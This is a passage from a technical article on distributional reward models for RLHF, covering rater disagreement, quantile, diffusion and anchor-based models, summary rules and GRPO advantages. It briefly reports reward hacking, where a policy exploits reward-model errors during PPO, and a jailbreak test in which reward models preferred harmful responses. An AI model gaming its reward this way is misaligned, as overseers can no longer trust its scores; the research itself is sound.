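Both models had a clearly lower r² when the data mixed two objectives. A single r² is harder to interpret, because the same helpfulness data gave 0.89 with one model and 0.63 with the other. A developer can use r² to compare datasets under one model, but shouldn't conclude from the 0.89 that hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation. Careless clicks also count as hidden context here, so a low r² doesn't show that raters have different values.

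### Using the strength of each preference

Zhang and colleagues built a mean-and-variance model that also uses MultiPref's labels for ties and for slight and significant preferences. It treats the difference between the two responses' utilities as a bell curve and divides it at fixed points:

- between −0.5 and 0.5, the rater declares a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction, the rater slightly prefers one response
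- beyond 1.5 in either direction, the rater significantly prefers one response

The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who give that label. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares.

With these labels, the model can distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose two responses have equal mean utilities, so each wins half the time regardless of the spread. If the difference in utilities has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences in each direction. Four ties therefore lower the predicted spread, while two significant preferences in each direction raise it.

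Zhang and colleagues also account for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. They set the correlation between the two utilities to the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. A higher correlation makes the difference between the utilities less variable. The model uses this correlation only during training.

For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier on soft labels for the five scores, again with the KL divergence as the loss.

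#### Can the models find contested pairs?

Zhang and colleagues trained all their own models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, using separate models for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested each model on 500 held-out examples, measuring how often it gave the higher reward to the response that a rater preferred, counting every rater's label. They also tested whether the models could identify pairs in which raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

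For the second test, they used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested to the model than a randomly chosen uncontested pair, so guessing gets 0.5. Each type of model needs its own measure of how contested a pair looks:

- For one-number models, a smaller gap between the rewards counts as more contested.
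- For mean-and-variance models, Zhang and colleagues compute |μ_X − μ_Y| − λ(σ_X + σ_Y), and a lower value counts as more contested. They tuned λ on 500 other examples.
- For the classifier, they multiply the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores. Perfect predictions would give response B 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and response A 0.

They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref only, because both had trained on HelpSteer2.

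| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Squared error, majority labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
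| Squared error, all labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier, KL loss | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

None of the single-score reward models did better than chance at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all the labels. The distributional models did better, and with the KL loss they predicted preferences about as accurately as the single-score models.

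The "earlier loss" is from Siththaranjan and colleagues and does not account for ties or preference strength. Models trained with it on MultiPref predicted preferences barely better than chance. The small size of the dataset may be part of the reason, since the same design predicted helpfulness preferences as well as a standard model on the much larger HH-RLHF (68.4% against 68.2%).

An AUROC of 0.648 is still weak for a filter. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested in this sense. If the scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, removing the 15% of pairs that look most contested would catch only about 27% of the contested ones, and nearly three quarters of the removed pairs would be uncontested.

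Because the test sets contain so few contested pairs, each AUROC also has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 means little. Label errors lower the scores too. With three to five raters, one careless rating can make a pair count as contested, and no model can predict that from the text.

The classifier's measure also misses some kinds of disagreement. Response C has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. One rater strongly disliked it, but nobody gave it a 5, so its product is 0, the same as for A.

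Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier to find contested prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. They used it to score responses from five leading language models and averaged the results for each prompt. Of the 50 prompts that looked most contested, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. Both are plausible causes of disagreement, but without a random sample of prompts for comparison, it isn't clear how much the classifier helped find them.

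### Where a bell curve fails

A bell curve has one peak in the middle, while response B's ratings have peaks at both ends. If a bell curve has B's exact mean and variance, and each value is rounded to the nearest point on the scale (with values beyond the ends counted as 1 or 5), the shares come out as follows:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's actual shares | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
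| Bell curve | 20% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 20% |

The bell curve makes B look as if its ratings were spread evenly over the whole scale, and it predicts half as many ratings of 1 as B received. This error matters if the reward depends on how many people strongly dislike the response, but not if it depends only on the mean and variance.

Training on comparisons can also make the predicted variance wrong. Suppose every rater gives one response a 4 and another a 2, and response B beats the first with 40% of raters and the second with 60%. A bell curve with B's true standard deviation of 1.79 would predict 29% and 71%. To match the actual results, the model has to raise B's standard deviation to 3.95, more than twice its true value.

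Categorical models can represent a distribution with two peaks, which may be one reason the five-way classifier had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2. But the classifier also learned from scores instead of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shape of the output contributed.

### Predicting quantiles

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts points along the distribution of scores. The τ quantile is the value below which a share τ of the scores fall. To learn it, the model uses a loss that penalizes errors differently in each direction:

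loss = τ × (rating − prediction) if the rating is at or above the prediction

loss = (1 − τ) × (prediction − rating) if the rating is below it

At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. For B's ratings, a prediction of 5 has a total loss of 1 and a prediction of 3 has a total loss of 4, so training moves the prediction toward 5. At τ = 0.5, the two losses are equal, and the best prediction is the median.

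Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness and code readability. A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a linear layer predicts each quantile from that list. A second network computes each attribute's weight from the prompt. The combined τ quantile is the weighted sum of the attributes' τ quantiles. Dorka trains the second network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the reward.

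Adding quantiles this way assumes that the raters who score a response lowest on one attribute also score it lowest on the others. Suppose half of the raters give a response's tone a 1 and half give it a 5, and its completeness gets the same split. With equal weights, the combined quantiles show half of the raters at 1 and half at 5. That is correct if the same raters dislike both. But if the raters who dislike the tone like the completeness, and vice versa, every rater has the same overall score of 3.

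On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen features scored 83.6. ArmoRM thus achieved most of the same gain over Bradley-Terry without predicting a distribution. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting labels better, but leaves training on raters' individual conflicting labels to future work. *Diffusion Reward Models* points out that separately fitted quantiles can also come out in the wrong order, with the 0.30 quantile above the 0.35 quantile.

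### Categories at unequal distances

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling*, predict the share of people who would put a response in each of six categories. Each category has a fixed reward:

| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

Cross-entropy doesn't account for how bad a wrong category is or for the order of a rating scale. Li and colleagues therefore use an optimal transport loss, which works like the Wasserstein distance but measures each move of probability by the difference in reward between the two categories. If 10% of the probability belongs in "neutral, harmless", putting it in "not helpful, harmless" adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the loss, and putting it in "not helpful, harmful" adds 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

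With this choice of costs, moving probability between "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" does not change the loss, because both have a reward of −1. The loss therefore does not train the model to distinguish a useless refusal from useful instructions for something dangerous.

Training uses the mean reward, calculated by multiplying each category's reward by its predicted share and adding the results. A response gets −1 if everyone finds it unhelpful but harmless, or if half of the people put it in the best category and half in the worst. The policy therefore receives no information about disagreement, and predicting a distribution can help only by making the mean more accurate.

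Li and colleagues had no real data on how crowds rate responses, so they asked a commercial language model to estimate how people would rate each response and to simulate people with different backgrounds. They built rating distributions for 24,000 responses and trained policies with PPO. Human evaluators then picked the best of five answers to new prompts. They picked the answer from the policy trained with the optimal transport loss 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for cross-entropy, 17.0% for a standard reward model and 13.6% for the untrained policy. Predicting a distribution with cross-entropy brought almost no gain over a standard reward model. The choice of loss seems to have mattered more, although this is one experiment with simulated ratings.

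### Drawing ratings from a diffusion model

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues use one to generate ratings. A frozen language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and response, and a small network takes ten steps to turn noise into a rating for each attribute. They normally repeat this 32 times with fresh noise to get a sample of possible ratings.

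In training, they mix a known rating with random noise and have the network predict the noise:

noisy rating = √a × rating + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The loss is the squared difference between the actual and predicted noise. A model trained with squared error to predict ratings directly learns only their mean, but the diffusion network also takes the noisy rating as input. When there is little noise, a noisy value near 5 probably came from a 5, and one near 1 probably came from a 1. For a response like B, the network therefore learns to move high values toward 5 and low values toward 1, so different starting noise leads to different ratings.

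The model can also learn from comparisons, using a Bradley-Terry loss and invented ratings that are 1 point higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The spread then has a different meaning. If people choose a certain kind of response half the time, half of its ratings in the training data are high and half are low, so the model may learn two peaks even if everyone finds these responses mediocre.

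#### Accuracy and use in training

The diffusion model trained on ratings averaged 66.2 across six scores from five reward-model benchmarks. ArmoRM, which had the same training data and a similar base model, averaged 62.3. More than half of the difference came from one benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0 and ArmoRM scored 64.6. A version of Dorka's quantile model averaged 64.1. The strongest model of similar size that predicts a single number averaged 76.9, but it was trained on far more data.

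Averaging many draws improves the model's accuracy. On RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the model was right 56.5% of the time with one draw and 65.6% with 32. Using a single draw as the reward would add a lot of noise to training.

Wang, He and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy scored 59.4 before training, 71.5 with ArmoRM and 74.8 with the diffusion model. It scored 73.6 with the reward model that supplied the frozen features, so the diffusion model's gain over the best single-score baseline was 1.2 points.

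#### Comparing the predictions with real raters

HelpSteer2 includes individual ratings, so the predicted spread can be tested directly. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's draws and the human ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was slightly better on two other distance measures. Wang, He and colleagues compared the model only with simple baselines like this one, so the test doesn't show whether diffusion predicts ratings better than a five-way classifier would.

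The model's draws formed separate groups for 63.2% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings were at most 1 point apart. Separate groups are therefore an unreliable sign of disagreement.

### Why comparisons can't fix the size of the spread

Mean-and-variance models have a more basic problem when they learn only who won each comparison. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that different means and variances can fit the same data equally well. The predicted chance of winning depends on

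(μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)

Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the difference between means unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number scales the top and bottom of the ratio equally, so the ratio doesn't change either. For example, the model predicts that X wins 76% of the time whether the means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. More comparisons can't determine which values are right, so statisticians call the model non-identifiable.

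A multiplier shared by all responses is fairly harmless, since it doesn't change which response has the larger spread, and it cancels out of r². But raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the proof also works with a different multiplier for each prompt. Comparison data alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a response to one prompt is more contested than a response to another, and a filter across prompts depends on that information. A network that shares its parameters across prompts may keep the multipliers similar, but the loss doesn't enforce this. The fixed cutoffs for ties and significant preferences in the model by Zhang and colleagues help, because multiplying everything by c would change the predicted share of ties.

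#### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by asking whether each response's utility is above two fixed thresholds, t₁ and t₂, which they call anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing the lower and the higher threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to them, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σz₁

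Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4. If 84% of utilities are above 2 and 16% are above 4, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 3. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

The remedy fixes the scale but still assumes a bell curve. For response B, 60% of the ratings are above 2 and 40% are above 4, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.95, the same overestimate as before.

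The training loss has two parts. One fits the share of raters who preferred each response, and the other fits whether each response falls below, between or above the two thresholds. Existing datasets rarely include threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues took scores from the Skywork reward model or from judges made by the AI company DeepSeek and used two cutoffs to sort them into the three categories. These labels don't record how many people would place a response above a threshold, but the theorem assumes that the labels and the raters' preferences come from the same distribution of utilities. If a judge gives a divisive joke a middling score, the label doesn't capture the disagreement, and the model may underestimate how much people's utilities vary.

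#### Results with anchors

Fang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested how often they chose the better response on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Mean and variance | With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
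| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Adding a variance without anchors did not consistently improve results. Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but little or not at all on PPE-P. With half of the anchor labels, the models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench. Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and spreads.

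The anchors also add judgments from stronger models, which could improve accuracy even if the anchors did not help with the variance. The main comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels, so it can't separate the two effects.

Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a policy with 1 billion parameters, both with PPO and with best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, graded the results on 500 held-out prompts. The models with anchors did best in best-of-N selection and kept scoring well throughout PPO. With the plain mean-and-variance model and with Bradley-Terry on majority labels, the grades soon fell during PPO. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the reward model.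 UltraRM gives one number per response, so the test measures UltraRM's estimate of average quality, not whether the policy served people with different tastes.

### Disagreement among raters and the model's own uncertainty

A reward model can predict a wide spread of ratings because raters disagree or because the model can't reliably estimate how good the response is. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their spread to represent only hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data, and Dorka likewise aims to model aleatoric uncertainty.

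In practice the two are hard to separate. Suppose a frozen language model represents two responses almost identically, but every rater gives one a 1 and the other a 5. The best prediction from that representation is a 50% chance of each score for both responses. Both then look as contested as B, although raters agree on each. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, but using a language model that represents the two responses more distinctly would. This may be one reason the diffusion model found separate groups for over a third of the responses that raters agreed on.

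An experiment by Wang, He and colleagues also shows that predicted spread includes more than differences in taste. They had their model choose the best of several answers and estimated from its draws how likely the runner-up was to be better. When they discarded the 30% of mathematics problems where the choice was least certain, the model's accuracy on the rest rose to 57.0%, from 50.8% on the full set. These problems have correct answers, so the spread mostly reflected the model's own uncertainty.

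Training several reward models on different samples of the data can help to separate the two. For any one response,

total variance = average of the models' predicted variances + variance of their predicted means

Suppose three models each predict a variance of 0.2 for a response, but their means are 2, 3 and 4. The first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.67, so most of the spread comes from the models' uncertainty about the mean, which more ratings of similar responses would help reduce. If all three predict a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.2, the second term is zero, and the spread is more likely to be real disagreement among raters. The method fails when all the models make the same error. Three models built on the frozen language model in the example above would all predict the same false split.

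Repeated human ratings can reveal such errors. If a model predicts a wide spread of ratings for each response in a group, but five people give each response nearly the same score, the predicted spread doesn't reflect disagreement among raters.

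## Turning a distribution of ratings back into one reward

A summary rule turns a distribution of ratings into the single reward that PPO and GRPO need. Developers can apply it to the ratings people gave or to those a reward model predicts. The rule determines whether disagreement lowers the reward, raises it or has no effect.

### Six rules and three responses

Response A's five raters all gave it a 3. B's ratings were 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and C's were 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. A developer could summarize them in several ways:

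- The mean is the ordinary average.
- The approval share is the share of raters who gave a 4 or a 5.
- The mean minus one standard deviation lowers the reward when ratings are spread out.
- The lowest rating ignores everyone except the least satisfied rater.
- The exponential rule is −b × log(average of exp(−rating / b)). It gives low ratings extra weight, and a smaller b gives them more.
- The optimistic exponential rule is b × log(average of exp(rating / b)), which gives high ratings extra weight.

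| Rule | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | C |
| Approval share | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3 | 1.21 | 2.2 | A |
| Lowest rating | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Exponential, b = 1 | 3 | 1.83 | 2.43 | A |
| Optimistic exponential, b = 1 | 3 | 4.17 | 3.79 | B |

Each response ranks first under at least one rule, even though the ratings don't change. The approval share counts a 1 and a 3 the same, so it doesn't reflect how much C's fifth rater disliked the response.

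The result also depends on how strongly a rule penalizes spread. If the developer subtracts only a quarter of a standard deviation, C gets 3.1 and beats A. The two tie at a third of a standard deviation, and A wins if the developer subtracts more.

In the exponential rule, b also controls how far the reward falls from the mean toward the lowest rating. With b = 1, exp(−rating) is 0.37 for a rating of 1 and 0.007 for a rating of 5, so a rating of 1 adds about 55 times as much to the average inside the logarithm. With b = 10, the rule gives B 2.84 and C 3.32, close to their means. With b = 0.1, it gives them 1.09 and 1.16, close to their lowest ratings. C gets a higher reward than A when b is above about 2.24 and a lower one when b is below that. Because b is measured in rating points, a developer who moves from a five-point scale to a 100-point scale has to change b as well.

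### Where the exponential rule comes from

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the exponential rule from the usual training objective. Developers normally maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

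(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

Hahami and colleagues ask which number should replace an uncertain reward. They imagine an adversary who can swap the predicted distribution of rewards for a worse one, with a penalty of b times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary minimizes the sum of the new average reward and the penalty, and that minimum is the cautious reward. Solving for it gives the exponential rule.

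For response B with b = 1, the adversary raises the share of 1s from 40% to 92% and cuts the share of 5s from 40% to under 2%. This lowers the average rating to 1.19, and adding the penalty of 0.64 for the change gives the 1.83 in the table. A larger b penalizes the same change more, so the rule approaches the mean when b is large and the lowest rating when b is small.

When ratings follow a bell curve, the exponential rule equals the mean minus variance/(2b). Earlier researchers applied this kind of variance penalty to groups of reward models but tuned its size by hand. For other distributions, the formula is only an approximation and can be far off. At b = 0.5, the formula gives B a reward of −0.2, lower than any rating B received, while the exponential rule gives 1.45.

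Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default for small samples, because the exact rule also depends on finer details of the distribution that can't be estimated reliably from a few ratings. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five samples from a normal distribution.

For simplicity, they set b equal to β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, while acknowledging that the two have different roles and needn't match. On a five-point scale with β = 0.1, the variance formula gives B and C rewards of −13 and −3.8, so the policy would avoid almost any disagreement.

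The optimistic rule comes from the same objective without the adversary. It averages exp(reward / β) over the possible rewards, and a few high values dominate that average. Hahami and colleagues prefer the cautious rule because they want to prevent reward hacking, and an optimistic reward would encourage the policy to write responses that the reward model might be overrating.

The argument is theoretical and concerns a reward model's uncertainty, so it applies less directly to raters with different tastes. If B's raters gave their real opinions, there is no hidden true reward to be cautious about, and b reflects how much extra weight the developer wants to give to dissatisfied people.

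### From rewards to advantages

Suppose A, B and C form one GRPO group. If the rewards are the mean ratings, the group's mean reward is 3.13 and its standard deviation is 0.19, so C's advantage is (3.4 − 3.13) / 0.19, or about 1.41. If each reward is instead the mean rating minus one standard deviation of that response's ratings, the rewards are 3, 1.21 and 2.2, with a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.73.

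| Rule | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Approval share | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.18 | −1.27 | 0.09 |
| Lowest rating | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Exponential, b = 1 | 1.22 | −1.23 | 0.02 |

If the reward is the mean rating, training makes C more likely and A and B less likely. If the reward is the mean minus one standard deviation, training makes A more likely and B less likely, and hardly changes how likely C is.

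#### Small gaps become large pushes

C's mean is only 0.4 points higher than the others', but its advantage is 2.12 higher. The advantages would be the same if C's mean were 3.004, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, only the sign of the difference remains. A group of A and C would get advantages of −1 and 1 under the mean, and 1 and −1 under the spread penalty.

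*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in a recommender system whose reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. Suppose one recommendation list in a group of eight contains an item that one of 40 people named, and the other seven lists score zero. That list gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One training run with this reward became unstable, but another run, with a control on length, did not, so the paper treats the example as a worst case.

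Small gaps between mean ratings are often noise. With five raters each, the means of B and C have standard errors of about 0.8 and 0.5, both larger than the 0.4-point gap between them. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes how such noise can change the sign of an advantage. If the true means are 3, 3 and 3.4, and each measured mean has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, then C, the best response, gets a negative advantage about 26% of the time.

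Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing that division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is the mean rating, Dr. GRPO's advantages for A, B and C are −0.13, −0.13 and 0.27. If the reward is the mean rating minus one standard deviation, they are 0.86, −0.93 and 0.06. So without the division, the spread penalty also produces much larger updates than the mean does.

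Even without the division, small gaps can still grow over a training run. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimization can magnify errors that look minor in the reward. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the best policy's odds of writing C instead of A by exp(4), or about 55.

#### What GRPO cancels

A penalty on the spread of ratings has an effect only if some responses to a prompt divide raters more than others. If every answer to a political question divides raters equally, the penalty lowers each answer's reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

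GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards helps when the reward model was trained on comparisons. Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons can't determine the scale of the predicted means and standard deviations for a prompt. If both are ten times too large, the mean minus one standard deviation is also ten times too large for every response, and the division corrects it. The division doesn't correct the exponential rule, because that rule's penalty depends on the variance, which would be 100 times too large while the mean is only ten times too large.

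### Experiments with cautious rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each jailbreak had one safe and one harmful response, and they measured how often a reward model preferred the harmful one. They also measured how often the model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

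The experiment used the models trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. A harmful but informative answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so a distributional model should predict a wide spread for it. The cautious rule used the 0.01 quantile, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reward model and rule | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
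|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower. The two categorical models differ only in the rule that turns the distribution into a reward, and using the cautious rule instead of the mean cut the rate of preferring the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy. The categorical model that used the mean did worse than the standard model, so the benefit came from the cautious rule.

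A standard model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing. A developer who knows which instruction each rater followed could instead train separate models for the two criteria. The quantile is more useful when nobody recorded that information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses and didn't train a policy on the quantile. A policy trained on it might find responses whose spread the reward model underestimates. The spread in their study also came from two different instructions, not from people who disagreed about the same question.

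#### Training a policy

Dorka did train policies. He fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with his quantile reward model. One used the mean of the predicted distribution as its reward, and the other used

reward = average of −exp(−λ × predicted rating)

This ranks responses in the same order as the exponential rule with b = 1/λ, because it leaves out only the logarithm and the factor b. But the gaps between rewards differ in size, so the updates differ too. With λ = 1, GRPO would give C an advantage of 0.24, compared with 0.02 under the exponential rule.

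The cautious policy had higher predicted scores from the 0.05 to the 0.25 quantile, and the two policies had similar average rewards. This suggests that training can make very poor responses less common without lowering average quality. But the same reward model supplied the training reward and the test scores, so the result mainly shows that the policy learned what the rule rewarded. People would have to rate the responses to show that fewer users disliked them.

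#### Choosing among finished responses

In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings, but they used the cautious rules to choose among responses a model had already written. Their basic method picks the response with the highest exponential value. A two-stage version finds all the responses whose exponential value is close to the best, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation. People not involved in the choice rated the results on prompts from MT-Bench.

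| Selection rule | Average score, all prompts | Standard deviation, all prompts | Average score, most contested fifth | Standard deviation, most contested fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 7.84 | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.74 |
| Two-stage | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

The cautious rules beat the highest mean on average score because the estimated means contain errors. If the true means had been known, no rule could have beaten choosing the highest one on that measure. Zou and colleagues give a reason to expect such errors. The standard error of a mean grows with the spread of the ratings, so a contested response is more likely to look best by luck. Penalizing spread partly corrects for this.

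The standard deviations in the last column are harder to interpret because the researchers identified the most contested prompts by how much raters disagreed about the response with the highest mean. Almost any other response to those prompts would probably have divided raters less.

Correcting for luck is a different reason for a spread penalty than protecting dissatisfied users. A penalty that corrects for luck should shrink as more people rate each response, because the standard error of B's mean falls from 0.8 with five raters to 0.08 with 500. A developer who worries about the users who would give B a 1 has no reason to relax the penalty as raters are added, because 40% of people would still dislike it.

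New responses usually have no human ratings when a system has to choose among them. For automated tests, Zou and colleagues therefore reworded each response several times, scored the versions with a reward model, and used the standard deviation of those scores as a substitute for human disagreement. The two had a rank correlation of 0.65, which is high enough to find many contested prompts, but a reward model's scores can also vary with wording for reasons unrelated to taste.

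The right size for a penalty is hard to know in advance. *RVPO* (2026) trained medical chatbots with a penalty on the variance between objectives, not between raters. As the penalty grew, performance on HealthBench rose and fell without a clear trend. Each setting had only one training run, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

### Training for the worst-off group

Using the lowest rating as the reward protects whichever individual rater likes a response least. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to groups. It aims for a policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, a goal called maximin.

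One method first divides the raters into groups, using only their comparisons. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable. It then retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it calculates each group's average reward under the current policy and uses the reward model of the group with the lowest average for the next PPO update.

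In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favored positive movie reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews but ignored length, while the maximin policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a mild test because the two goals are easy to combine.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to simulate pairs of user groups with different preferences and trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times larger, it predicted only 42%, worse than guessing. For this pair of groups, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with the untrained model's:

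| Training | Win rate, larger group's preferences | Win rate, smaller group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups in a 10:1 ratio | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With the 10:1 data, the smaller group was worse off than with no training. Maximin added 15 points over the single reward with that data, and 8 points over the single reward with equal groups. The 8-point gain is the closer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the groups only from an even mix of users. In two other pairs of groups, the gains were 2 and 3 points. All the tests used the same 50 prompts, so these smaller gains could easily be chance.

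#### Averages over many responses

Maximin compares each group's average rating across all the policy's responses, whereas taking the lowest rating scores each response separately. Suppose older and younger readers both give response A a 3. Older readers give response P a 5 and younger readers give it a 2, while response Q gets the reverse. Taking the lowest rating favors A, but maximin favors producing P and Q equally often, because each group's average is then 3.5.

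If the reward for each response is the score from its least satisfied group, A gets 3 while P and Q get 2, so the policy always writes A. But each group rates one of P and Q 5 and the other 2, so a policy that writes each half the time gives both groups an average of 3.5. Maximin selects this policy because it maximizes the lowest group average across responses. Since different responses can favor different groups, maximin is less likely to settle on middling answers.

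Maximin also needs scores that are comparable between groups. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would not change its predictions. That group would then rarely have the lowest average, so training would neglect it. Ratings on a shared scale reduce this problem, but one group may still use the scale more strictly than another.

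The method treats every group the same, whatever its size. This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend heavily on how raters are divided into groups. If the algorithm puts a few careless raters into a group of their own, much of the training may go toward fitting the policy to their ratings.

### How many objectors can block a response

The choice between these rules is partly a choice about whose dissatisfaction matters. Suppose most raters give one response a 4 and the rest give it a 1, while everyone gives response A a 3. The rule determines how many raters must give the first response a 1 before A gets the higher reward.

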